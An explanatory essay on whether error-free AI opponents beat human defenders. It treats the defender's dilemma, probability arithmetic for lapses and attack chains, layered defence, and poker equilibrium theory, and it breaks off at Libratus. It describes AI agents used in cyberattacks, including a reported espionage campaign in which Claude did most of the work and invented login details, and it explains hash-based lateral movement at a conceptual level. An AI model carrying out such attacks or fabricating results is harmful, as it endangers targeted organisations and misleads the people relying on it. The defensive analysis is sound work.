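# AI opponents that rarely make mistakes, and what they demand of human defenders

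## What the claim says and the arithmetic behind it

An AI opponent is software that competes directly with people: a poker program, a chess engine, an automated negotiator, or an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) that tries to break into a computer network. One common explanation for their success is that software does not get tired. An analyst watching a company's network may dismiss an alert at four in the morning that she would have read carefully at noon, while the program attacking the network works the same way at both hours.

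The claim is that AI opponents rarely make mistakes, people make them regularly, and a single mistake can lose everything in some contests, so people in those contests must never make one. This conclusion depends on all three premises, and each premise needs its own evidence.

People clearly make mistakes, but the claim that AI opponents rarely do is less certain than it sounds. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. This is true of the processor, but a program can behave erratically on a processor that never fails. A language model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a US expert review,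 describes the outputs of generative AI as probabilistic and notes that these systems come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour. Whether one mistake loses everything depends on the rules. A chess player who leaves the queen undefended usually loses the game, while a poker player who misplays a hand may lose only some chips.

### Lapses, skill, consistency and blind spots

A *lapse* is a failure, caused by fatigue, distraction or haste, to do something one can do and usually does. A driver who has stopped at the same traffic light for ten years, and one morning drives through it while thinking about a phone call, has had a lapse.

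*Skill* is how well someone normally performs. A concert pianist is more skilled than a first-year pupil, even on a bad evening. *Consistency* is how rarely someone has lapses, whatever their level of skill. A pupil who plays one simple tune every evening without a wrong note is very consistent but not very skilled.

A *blind spot* is an error that recurs whenever the same situation comes up, no matter how consistent the performance is otherwise. Someone who believes that "separate" has three e's will misspell it every time, even when well rested.

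These terms also apply to software, except that fatigue doesn't cause its failures. A model that completes a task in nineteen runs out of twenty can do the task and usually does, so its one failure resembles a human lapse. The arithmetic below depends only on this pattern of usual success and occasional failure.

### The defender's dilemma

The claim draws on an old saying in computer security, known as the *defender's dilemma*, that the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. An early version appears in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). Roger Schell was a US Air Force officer who had served on "tiger teams", groups ordered to break into computers that their owners thought secure. Every team he served on found serious weaknesses within hours or days. When the manufacturer Honeywell corrected all the flaws that the team had reported in one system, the corrections opened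 a new hole, and the team got in again. New teams also tended to find holes that earlier teams had missed. Schell concluded that the designer has to find and patch every hole while the enemy needs only one, which he called "a rather unbalanced contest".

The best-known wording of the claim comes from a statement the IRA issued after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes it: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

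By the turn of the century the idea was a commonplace of the security literature. Bruce Schneier's book *Secrets & Lies* put it to a general readership, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The next battlefield* passed on the line that an attacker needs to find one successful attack. The textbook *Writing Secure Code* (2002), whose contents page O'Reilly carries, has a section under the name "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", with four principles:

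- The defender must cover all points, and the attacker can pick the weakest.
- The defender can prepare only for known attacks, and the attacker can look for unknown ones.
- The defender must be constantly vigilant, and the attacker can strike at will.
- The defender must keep to the rules, and the attacker can cheat.

Only the principle about vigilance concerns lapses. The rest would hold even for a defender who never lapsed. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours of testing. In a year Paddy finds about one bug. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs and gives a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. (Anderson's stated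 rates actually yield 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is worse for Brian.) Brian has ten thousand times as much testing as Paddy and never lapses, but Paddy most likely still has a bug he can exploit.

So the defender's dilemma is broader than the claim about AI opponents. A case in which an attacker beat a defender is evidence for the dilemma, but it is evidence about consistency only if a lapse decided the outcome.

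### The defender's formula

Let p be the chance that a person lapses on any one trial, where a trial might be one alert to read, one email to judge or one move to play. The chance of getting through a single trial without a lapse is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a careful person lapses once in 200 trials, so that p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one lapse is 63% over 200 trials and 99% over 1,000. If training or more sleep halves the rate to 0.25%, the chance over 200 trials drops to 39%, a real gain, but over 1,000 trials it is still 92%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 trials, a person would have to lapse no more than about once in 100,000 trials, which is close to what people would have to achieve to follow the advice "never slip".

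This formula does not include the attacker's error rate, so the defender's 63% is the same however often the attacker makes mistakes.

A lapse does harm only if an opponent exploits it. If q is the chance that the opponent exploits a given lapse, the chance of at least one harmful lapse is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. With p at 0.5% and 200 trials, an opponent who exploits every lapse succeeds 63% of the time. An equally alert opponent who misses one opportunity in twenty succeeds 61% of the time, so perfect consistency adds only two percentage points. An opponent who is present for only one lapse in ten succeeds about 10% of the time. A tireless program is dangerous to this defender because it is always there, trying everything, and a sloppy program could do the same.

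### The attacker's formula

Attackers also usually have to complete a chain of steps to reach the valuable data in a network, such as finding a way in, stealing a password, and using it to reach a second machine. If each of k steps succeeds with probability s, and one failure ends the attempt, the whole chain succeeds with probability s^k.

Small error rates compound over a long chain of steps, so the attacker's consistency matters a great deal. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a 32-step chain only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the attacker completes it 72% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time.

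An attacker is much more likely to complete a long attack if it can retry failed steps. If each step allows one retry without penalty, an attacker with a 95% success rate per attempt fails a step only by failing twice, which happens one time in 400. Its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%.

| Success rate per step | 32 steps, no retries | 32 steps, one free retry per step |
|---|---|---|
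| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |
| 99.9% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Without retries, the attacker at 99% leads the attacker at 95% by 53 percentage points. With one retry, the lead is under eight points. But a retry only helps when the failure was a lapse. If the attacker fails a step because it doesn't know how to do it, the second try fails too.

Restarting the whole chain has a similar effect, so an attacker who is patient or can run many copies of the same program doesn't need much consistency. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", because a breach needs any one path to succeed, and a path succeeds only if every step on it does. If the attacker succeeds at each step 95% of the time, one run down a 32-step path works 19% of the time, but at least one of five independent runs works 66% of the time, and at least one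 of ten works 88% of the time.

Much then depends on whether attackers face consequences for failed attempts. For a long time, they mostly didn't. The National Academies' *Information Systems Security*, a 1999 chapter on US military networks, observed that an attacker "pays no penalty for failed attacks". It compared the attacker to a truck bomber whom guards turn away at the gate but allow to leave, so that he can come back with a better disguise. No commander would give a bomber 10,000 such tries, but commanders had to let a hacker dial all 10,000 numbers on a base's telephone exchange in search of a modem.

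Failures can also set the attacker back. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in the RAND study *The Defender's Dilemma*, assume that hackers weigh the effort of breaking in against the likely gain, so a harder target may not be worth attacking even if it can be breached. A failed step may also raise an alarm. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) describes the reverse of the old saying, in which the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, similarly argues that good monitoring forces attackers to be perfect. The defender's formula then applies to the attacker. If each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of leaving a trace that somebody notices, the chance of at least one being noticed is 81%. At 1% per step, it is 28%.

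Consistency therefore matters to an attacker mainly where failures have consequences. The same intrusion may include stages where they do and stages where they don't. *Five Lies and a Truth*, a conference talk against the defender's dilemma, argues that the saying covers only the initial point of entry, a narrow slice of an attack. An attacker often loses little from a failed attempt to get in, but has more to lose from a mistake once inside, at least if anyone is watching.

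### How real contests break the assumptions

Both formulas assume that trials are independent and that rates stay fixed. Neither assumption survives contact with people for long.

Human lapses come in clusters, because a tired person who has missed one alert is more likely to miss the next. Suppose an analyst reads 200 alerts per shift and averages a 0.5% lapse rate, but all her lapses fall on one bad shift in ten, when the rate is 5%. The chance of at least one lapse on a given shift is then about 10%, where the formula gave 63%, but on the bad shift she has about ten lapses. Her average rate is the same as that of an analyst who lapses at random, though the two need different help.

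Opponents also change the rates. Michael Howard, in Microsoft's *What is it that makes security hard?*, contrasts security with reliability engineering, where the "enemy" is a machine fault that will not adapt to defeat the engineer. An attacker may well wait for a public holiday to attack, and then p in the formula should be the defender's rate at the worst hour of the year.

Barriers, like people, do not always fail independently. If three barriers each fail 5% of the time and their weaknesses are unrelated, all three will fail together once in 8,000 attacks. If all three run on the same flawed operating system, an attacker who discovers the flaw may get through all of them. According to the National Academies' 1999 chapter, layered defence depends on this independence.

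Finally, the attacker's steps are not equally hard. An attacker who succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of 31 easy steps and 20% of the time at one difficult step has an overall success rate of 19%, the same as an attacker who succeeds 95% of the time at each of the 32 steps. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether an attacker needs to become more consistent or learn how to do one difficult step.

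### What a clean test would look like

The main obstacle to testing the claim is that AI opponents differ from human ones in several ways at once. A strong chess engine differs from a human player in both skill and lapse rate, and an AI attacker may also differ from a human one in speed and number of attempts. When the machine wins, it is therefore unclear which difference was responsible.

A clean test would hold skill fixed and vary the lapse rate. The simplest way is to take one poker or chess program and replace its chosen move with a poor one on a random 0%, 1% or 5% of turns. For a hacking agent, the experimenter would make the same share of its commands go wrong. Every version would face the same opponents, with the same time and number of attempts. Because the program's normal play is identical throughout, any difference in results would come from the lapses. If the claim is right,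 even the 1% version should do markedly worse. A second comparison, between a stronger program with added lapses and a weaker one with none, would show how much skill a given amount of consistency is worth.

For attackers, the experimenter would run everything twice, once with free retries and once with an alarm that ends the attempt at the first failure. The arithmetic predicts that lapses will have a small effect with free retries and a large one with the alarm. The score should be the *average success rate*, the share of all attempts that succeed. Counting a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works would hide the effect of lapses, because the attacker with a 19% success rate would score 88%. Recreating each failed situation would also help. If the program usually gets it right the second time, the failure was a lapse, and if it keeps failing in the same way, it has a blind spot.

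Nobody can adjust a person's lapse rate so precisely. The nearest equivalent is to test the same analysts against the same attacker on comparable alerts, first after a night's sleep and again at the end of a night shift.

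## Four views of whether consistency wins

Few people who argue about AI opponents can cite a test of that kind. They reason from tennis, computer hardware or years spent chasing intruders, and they hold four views. The first is that consistency wins, and the second is that a well-built defence survives mistakes. The third is that skill, speed and volume matter more than consistency, and the fourth is that the real contest is between those who automate and those who do not. Several people hold more than one of these views.

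### Consistency wins

The best argument for this view began as advice to people who would never be good at tennis. Simon Ramo, a scientist who helped found the aerospace company TRW, gave it in his book *Extraordinary Tennis for the Ordinary Player*. According to Sports Illustrated's *If you must be mediocre at tennis* (1970), Ramo thought that professionals and ordinary players play different games. He told ordinary players to stop rushing the net and smashing the first serve, and to use what he called the "micro-cannonball" instead, a fairly slow serve that usually lands in the box and that an ordinary opponent tends to hit into the net.

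Charles Ellis, a writer on investment, generalized this into a theory. The winner's good play decides a winner's game, while the loser's mistakes decide a loser's game, so one wins a loser's game by avoiding mistakes (Ellis, 1995, *The Loser's Game*). A later book chapter, also titled *The Loser's Game*, describes how Ramo checked the idea by ignoring the usual score and counting points won against points lost. Good play decided about 80% of the points in expert tennis, while errors decided about 80% in amateur tennis. An amateur who keeps getting the ball back will therefore beat many opponents who try for brilliant shots.

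The same chapter extends the idea to golf, flying and war. It quotes the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison, who held that "the side that makes the fewest strategic errors wins the war". Flying changed from one kind of game to the other. Early pilots needed daring, while a modern airline pilot's one rule is to make no mistakes.

On this view, a person facing a tireless program is in the position of Ramo's amateur and will lose mainly through their own errors. Network intrusions have a rough equivalent of Ramo's count of lost points. DeMeo and Washington's *Automating the Cyber Kill Chain With Agentic AI* cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which preventable gaps helped the intruder in more than 90% of breaches.

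However, the mistakes that decide a loser's game need not be lapses. Many amateurs double-fault because they lack the skill to serve reliably. A company's failure to set up a second login check isn't a momentary lapse caused by tiredness either. Morison's claim also applies only "other things being equal", and they rarely are between a person and a program.

Ellis's own main example, the index fund, is easy to misread as consistency beating skill. An index fund buys the whole market, with no judgements to get wrong, and over long periods it beats most professional fund managers. *The Loser's Game* explains this mostly by cost. Professional managers now make up nearly the whole market, so as a group they cannot beat it. They also pay fees and trading costs, which the chapter puts at about 3.25% a year and which greater consistency would not reduce.

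Lists of machines' advantages over people also give reliability less weight than one might expect. In a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom names ten advantages and groups reliability with lifespan and sensors as one of them, while speed and the ease of copying software each get their own item. He argues that neurons are noisier than transistors, so a brain must use several of them to store one bit of information, and a digital mind might avoid some of that redundancy. He does not discuss whether making fewer errors wins contests.

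Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, comes closer. He writes that a mind that never got bored or tired "would have a clear advantage over humans". He suggests that if engineers could run a human mind as software, they could save a copy while it was rested and restore it whenever the running version tired. He separately discusses biased reasoning as a human handicap that a machine might lack and might exploit in us. In the terms used here, most such biases are blind spots, because a well-rested person has them too. Sotala and Bostrom both support the premise that machines need not tire, but neither argues that this would decide a contest.

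A longer-range argument covers decisions of every kind. Chess programs already give better advice than any person, and AI systems may eventually do the same in almost every field. People and governments that take the advice will then stop making foolish errors, and those that refuse it will gradually lose power to them. The dangerous period is just before this, when AI is advancing quickly and people still make the important decisions, often in a hurry. They will also face new situations, for which good automated advice is likely to come last. This is a serious reason to worry about human mistakes in the coming years, but it does not show that consistency alone wins, because the argument assumes advisers that are both more reliable and more skilled than people.

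Among security specialists, DeMeo and Washington state the consistency view most plainly, warning of agents that "don't sleep, don't fatigue and don't pause for committee approval". Anne Neuberger, formerly of the US National Security Agency, says in a conference report by the training company SANS that attackers used to try one doorknob at a time and can now "jiggle every doorknob all at once". In CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be ‘insane’* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, predicts "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". His new company, Armadin, builds AI agents that break into networks. When it tested a very large company with a strong security team, it found a serious weakness in every application it examined.

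Mandia has a product to sell, but he also has long experience of real intrusions. He cites the "scale and scope and total recall" of AI agents. Neuberger cites the number of doors, and an attacker that tries every door at once can get in even if it makes some mistakes. Only DeMeo and Washington mention fatigue.

### A good defence survives mistakes

Richard Bejtlich, who writes the blog TaoSecurity, partly accepts the defender's dilemma, agreeing that in most networks an intruder who gains one foothold can quickly take over the rest. But that takeover worsens what he calls the "intruder's dilemma", in which defenders can start responding once they notice a single sign of the intruder. An intruder who wants the whole company has to touch more computers than one who wants a single laptop, and each may hold signs of the intrusion, so somebody is more likely to notice a larger intrusion.

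The intruder's dilemma exists only if the company can see what happens on its computers and knows what to look for. Bejtlich points out that security teams often can't arrange this themselves because other departments own the machines. The company therefore has to create the dilemma by paying for records and for people or software to examine them.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, puts more weight on preventing the takeover. In the September 2026 MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie*, he criticises companies that sell AI defences by claiming that only AI can keep up with AI attackers. He writes that very fast attacks are not new. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, which used no AI, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds.

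Hutchins explains how one infected laptop can let an intruder take over a whole network. Suppose a support technician has logged in to the laptop remotely with a powerful account. Windows may keep a scrambled version of the technician's password, called a hash, in the laptop's memory. The intruder copies the hash, which many systems accept in place of the password, and logs in to other machines as the technician. If every laptop has the same local administrator password, a stolen hash of that password may open all of them. The intruder moves from machine to machine until they find an account that controls the network, and can then encrypt everything and demand a ransom.

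Reading alerts faster does not solve this, because the company still has to declare an incident, decide what to do and lock the intruder out, which can take days. Hutchins gives the example of a company that needs 30 minutes to lock an intruder out, when the average intruder in 2025 needed 29 minutes to move to another machine or account. The company would be too late even if an AI analyst read the alert instantly.

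He recommends removing the opportunity. Windows can store the hashes where an intruder on the laptop cannot reach them, and it can give each machine a different administrator password. Most laptops don't need to connect to one another, so the network can block those connections. Technicians can do support work from accounts with fewer privileges. Some alerts, such as those for the copying of password hashes, are rarely false, so ordinary security software can respond to them by disconnecting the machine without waiting for a person.

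With these measures in place, the company may still be safe even if the analyst misses the alert at four in the morning. People can make mistakes when setting them up, such as leaving the old shared password on one laptop. But they can do this work in the daytime, and a colleague or a script can check every laptop afterwards, whereas an analyst on a night shift may get only one look at an alert.

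Hutchins's argument about the attackers is weaker. He wrote that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, and he cited a leading model's failure in seven of ten attempts on an undefended practice network, but later models have done better. According to SANS, Jacob Klein of Anthropic reported that 48% of the malicious users his company tracked had gained meaningful capability from AI between July 2025 and February 2026. By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was advising organisations on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks" (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026).

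The newer attacks still partly support his remedy. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Hutchins was wrong about how soon attackers would adopt AI, but basic precautions would probably have stopped much of this campaign.

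#### When layers fail together

Even a small weakness that all the layers of defense share can undo most of their benefit. Suppose a company has three layers, such as an email filter, security software on each laptop and a system that monitors the network, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the intruder has a stolen administrator password, and all three layers treat them as a legitimate administrator. Those attacks all succeed. Of the other 95%, one in a thousand succeeds, as before. In total, about 5.1% of attacks succeed (5% + 0.95 × 0.1%), roughly fifty times as many as before.

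| Defence | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| The same layers, with a shared weakness in 5% of attacks | 5.1% |
| A fourth layer added, with the same shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Three layers, each missing only 5% of other attacks, with the same shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Three layers each missing 10%, with the shared weakness cut to 1% of attacks | 1.1% |

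Adding a fourth layer barely helps, nor does halving the rate at which each layer misses ordinary attacks. Protecting the administrator password helps a great deal, which is why Hutchins spends so much of his essay on passwords. Testing the layers one at a time would also make the defense look stronger than it is. Each would miss 14.5% of all attacks, and someone who multiplied the three rates would expect only 0.3% to get through.

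Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI-assisted hacking undermines layered defence against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale. A simple calculation supports the worry. If defenders throw the attacker out after every failure, so that it has to start again, three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks will take an average of 1,000 attempts to beat. If the attacker can stay behind each layer it has passed and keep trying the next, the same layers will take an average of 30 attempts, or ten each.

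Defenders can also set traps. At the SANS conference, Ismael Valenzuela argued that autonomous agents are fast but fragile, because they trust what they find in their surroundings. A fake password or a decoy computer with a tempting name may derail an automated attack. If an agent takes the same bait every time, its consistency helps the defender.

Some people who expect attackers to gain the most from AI also recommend layered defenses. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, told CyberScoop in March 2026 that defenders cannot solve the problem by patching. He advised them to concentrate on stopping intruders from moving through a network and staying in it. He thought those steps were harder to automate than breaking in.

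### Skill, speed and volume decide

Ramo's advice was to be steady and let the opponent make the mistakes. The security blogger bulutmf, in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, argues that an attacker may do better with an erratic program. If someone asks a language model the same question ten times, one answer may be far better than the others. An attacker can ask for twenty versions of a deceptive email and send only the best.

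Suppose an email must score at least 75 out of 100 for quality to fool a particular accountant. One program writes emails that all score 60, so it never fools the accountant. Another writes emails whose scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80. They also average 60, but one in eight is good enough, and ten drafts have a 74% chance of including at least one that is. An attacker who can recognise the best draft can send only that one, so the others never reach anybody who could report them.

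Speed makes this kind of selection easy. DeMeo and Washington cite IBM research in which AI produced a convincing phishing email in five minutes, while experienced people took 16 hours. Sotala points out more generally that a mind running 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month on it every year. Neither advantage depends on making fewer mistakes.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows the limits of volume. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's model Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Claude also invented some login details and presented some public information as stolen secrets. In bulutmf's view, the attackers could easily tolerate these errors. Maschmeyer (2026) stresses in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*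 that the campaign failed against most of its targets.

The four views disagree less than it seems, because whether consistency wins largely depends on what the attacker wants. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, a thief who attacks thirty companies and would settle for any of them has a 96% chance of breaking into at least one, while a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has a 10% chance.

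Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes this as the difference between efficiency and effectiveness. An efficient attacker does more with less effort. An effective one reliably gets into the system that matters, does what it came to do and avoids detection. In his view, AI has clearly made attackers more efficient, but there is little evidence that it has made capable ones more effective. He bases this on a theory set out in *Deception and Detection* (2026), that attack depends on deceiving people and systems, defence depends on detecting the deception, and current AI is better at detection than at deception. He expects automation to help attackers most with finding weaknesses and less with each later step, the last of which is producing the final effect.

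Maschmeyer's cases fit his theory fairly well. Xbow, an AI system, topped the rankings of the bug-reporting site HackerOne in June 2025 after submitting nearly 1,000 flaws. One researcher who reviewed them found many fairly basic. Hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, giving the models more than 1,000 instructions. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than fifteen times as much without AI. Maschmeyer concludes that AI will mostly help weaker attackers against poorly defended targets, and may make the most skilled attackers less effective.

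That last prediction now looks doubtful. It rests on limits that Maschmeyer considers intrinsic to large language models, and his cases end in early 2026. In December 2026, Britain's NCSC described a large jump in attacking ability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and warned that it changes the risks for every organisation. Maschmeyer's distinction between skill and consistency holds even if his forecast is wrong. A program that begins to break into well-defended networks may have learned to do something new, which would be a gain in skill whether or not it also made fewer mistakes.

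### The real divide is automation

Defenders can answer a tireless attacker with software instead of a tired analyst, because software can read an alert at four in the morning exactly as it would at noon. Maschmeyer expects attackers and defenders to adopt AI unevenly at first, and thinks that whichever side has not automated will be at a disadvantage. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) points out that Anthropic used AI to detect and stop the espionage campaign, and calls for a network of defensive agents that react faster than any person.

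Others have described what such a defence would do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses for AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, urges defenders to patch within months the flaws that new models reveal, and then to run AI defences that watch constantly. Mandia, despite his warnings, is hopeful about the period a few years from now. He thinks defenders can build attacking agents and use them to train autonomous defences. The security writer Bruce Schneier, interviewed by Google Cloud, also expects systems that constantly attack and patch themselves. He says this will take a lot of work, because software vendors won't like customers modifying their products every other day on an AI's advice.

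Defenders control the sensors and the security settings, as bulutmf notes, so they can check a model's suggestion against their own records, try it on a small scale and undo it if it goes wrong, which attackers can seldom do. Google's Big Sleep project found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in a similar way. A language model looked for possible flaws in the code, and testing tools and human reviewers checked what it proposed. A model that is often wrong can still be part of a reliable system if something catches its errors before they do harm.

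Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attacking program gets a clear signal of success, because its exploit either works or doesn't, but defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, whereas defenders act on systems their organisation is using. A bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. For that reason, Chismon writes, a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

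Errors therefore matter more for the defender than for the attacker. A defensive program that handles 10,000 alerts a day and is right 99% of the time makes 100 wrong decisions a day. An attacking program that is right only 1% of the time still succeeds 100 times in 10,000 attempts. bulutmf adds that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. An analyst who disconnects the wrong computer has to explain the mistake at a meeting, but an organization may permanently stop using an AI agent that does the same.

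Defenders may also start later. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025), the head of Palo Alto Networks expects attackers to deploy AI faster than defenders. Axios notes that this is partly a sales pitch, since the company sells defences. DeMeo and Washington, who want defenders to automate, think catching up will take at least several years.

Chismon is open to automation. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Hutchins's proposal to disconnect a laptop as soon as someone copies its password hashes does well on these criteria, because it usually affects one employee and the company can reconnect the laptop within minutes. Letting an AI agent rewrite a hospital's firewall rules does much worse. Defenders can probably automate many small, reversible actions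 now and leave the large ones to people, though those people may still have to make decisions while tired, against an AI opponent that does not tire.

### Where the views part

These views can each be right about some contests and wrong about others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) identifies forty-four ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it favours attack or defence. The main disagreements are about five points:

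- Whether errors decide the contest. Ramo found that they decide most points in amateur tennis and few in professional tennis. If consistency is what makes AI opponents win, then people should be losing to them through lapses, in positions that a rested person of the same skill would have held.
- How consistent AI opponents are. DeMeo and Washington stress that agents never tire, but the model in the espionage campaign invented login details.
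- Whether anyone punishes those mistakes. Bejtlich and Hutchins think that a well-run network can catch an intruder by its errors and by the actions it cannot avoid. The case for volume is strongest where an attacker can fail cheaply and try again.
- Who gains from tireless search. Mandia and Stamos expect attackers to benefit first, because finding a flaw has become much faster than fixing one. CSIS hopes that defenders will use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.
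- Whether organisations can absorb human lapses. Hutchins thinks that they mostly can, with precautions that already exist. Lohn doubts that layers will hold against an attacker who adapts, and Chismon doubts that machines can yet take over the decisions in which a human lapse would do the most damage.

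## Poker and chess: when an opponent's mistakes decide the game

Games are the easiest place to test whether errors decide a contest, because the rules are fixed and a computer can often calculate how much a mistake hurts a player's chances. Poker is especially useful because its theory describes a strategy that cannot lose in the long run and profits only when the opponent makes mistakes. This is similar to how Ramo advised ordinary tennis players to play.

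### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can do better by being the only one to change. Suppose Alice and Bob play an equilibrium pair and Alice wins an average of v per game. If Bob changes his strategy, he cannot gain, by definition. Because his gains are her losses, Alice cannot lose by it. Write u(a, b) for Alice's average winnings when she plays a and he plays b, and a\* and b\* for the equilibrium pair. Then, for every strategy b that Bob might try,

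u(a\*, b) ≥ u(a\*, b\*) = v.

Alice therefore averages at least v, the value of the game, even if Bob knows her strategy. This value can be negative for one of the seats. Poker players take turns acting first, so the advantage and disadvantage of the two seats cancel out, and a player who uses equilibrium strategies in both seats averages at least zero. That player can still lose over thousands of hands because of bad cards.

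The guarantee does not cover how much Alice will win. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. If Alice does this against a man who always plays rock, she gains nothing from his play, though it could hardly be worse, because she still wins a third of the games, draws a third and loses a third.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to separate two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake loses money even against a perfect opponent who makes no attempt to take advantage of it. In a frequency mistake, the player takes an action that would be reasonable now and then, but takes it too often or too rarely. An equilibrium strategy profits from expected-value mistakes but gains nothing from pure frequency mistakes, such as the man's fondness for rock.

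### A poker game small enough to solve

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a two-player poker game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, the ante, and receives one card. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means passing without betting. If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the bet or fold and lose the ante. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet one chip, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

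At equilibrium, if the first player bets, the second player calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. If the first player checks, the second player bets the king, checks the queen, and bluffs with the jack one time in three.

The first player has many equilibrium strategies, but two are enough here. Under one, the player always opens with a check. If the second player then bets, the first player calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. Under the other, the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack one time in three, and always checks the queen. If the second player bets after a check, the first player calls with the queen two times in three and folds the jack.

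The table gives the first player's average winnings for each of the six equally likely deals. In the last column, the second player's one mistake is calling every bet with the jack.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Never bets first | Always bets the king | Always bets the king; opponent calls with the jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | +1 | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 | +1 | +2 |
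| Queen | King | −4/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| **Average** | | **−1/18** | **−1/18** | **+1/9** |

In the "never bets first" column, suppose the first player holds the queen and the second holds the jack. Two times in three, both players check and the first player wins one chip. One time in three, the second player bluffs. The first player calls a third of these bluffs, winning two chips, and folds to the rest, losing one, for an average of zero. The total is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. The other entries are calculated the same way. Each of the first two columns adds up to −1/3, and dividing by the six possible deals gives −1/18 of a chip per hand.

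Calling with the jack is an expected-value mistake because the jack cannot beat anything. The caller loses one extra chip when the first player holds the king and bets, a deal that comes up one time in six. The first player therefore gains 1/6 on average, going from −1/18 to +1/9. The strategy that never bets first is also perfect in the theory's sense, but it gains nothing from this mistake because it never gives the opponent a bet to call.

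If the second player instead calls every bet with the queen, a frequency mistake, both equilibrium strategies still average −1/18. A first player who noticed could stop bluffing with the jack and keep betting the king, which raises the average to +1/18. But taking advantage of an opponent's habits means giving up some protection. If the opponent noticed the change and began folding the queen to every bet, the first player's average would drop to −1/9, below the guaranteed level.

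Programs can limit this risk. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built one that counts how often its opponent takes each action and leaves equilibrium only when it finds a clear bias. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the most that a perfect opponent could win against that strategy and rejects it if the figure is above a set limit. In Leduc hold'em, another small poker game, this program made 6.2 times as much extra profit as a method that waited for proof that a full counter-strategy would be profitable. Against one flawed opponent, a compromise strategy earned 46% of the available gain with 6% of the risk of the full counter-strategy. The calculation is exact only in games small enough for a computer to search completely.

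### Libratus and the four professionals

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any number of chips, has about 10^161 decision points. In 2017, Libratus became the first program to beat leading specialists at it. Brown and Sandholm describe the program's three parts in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

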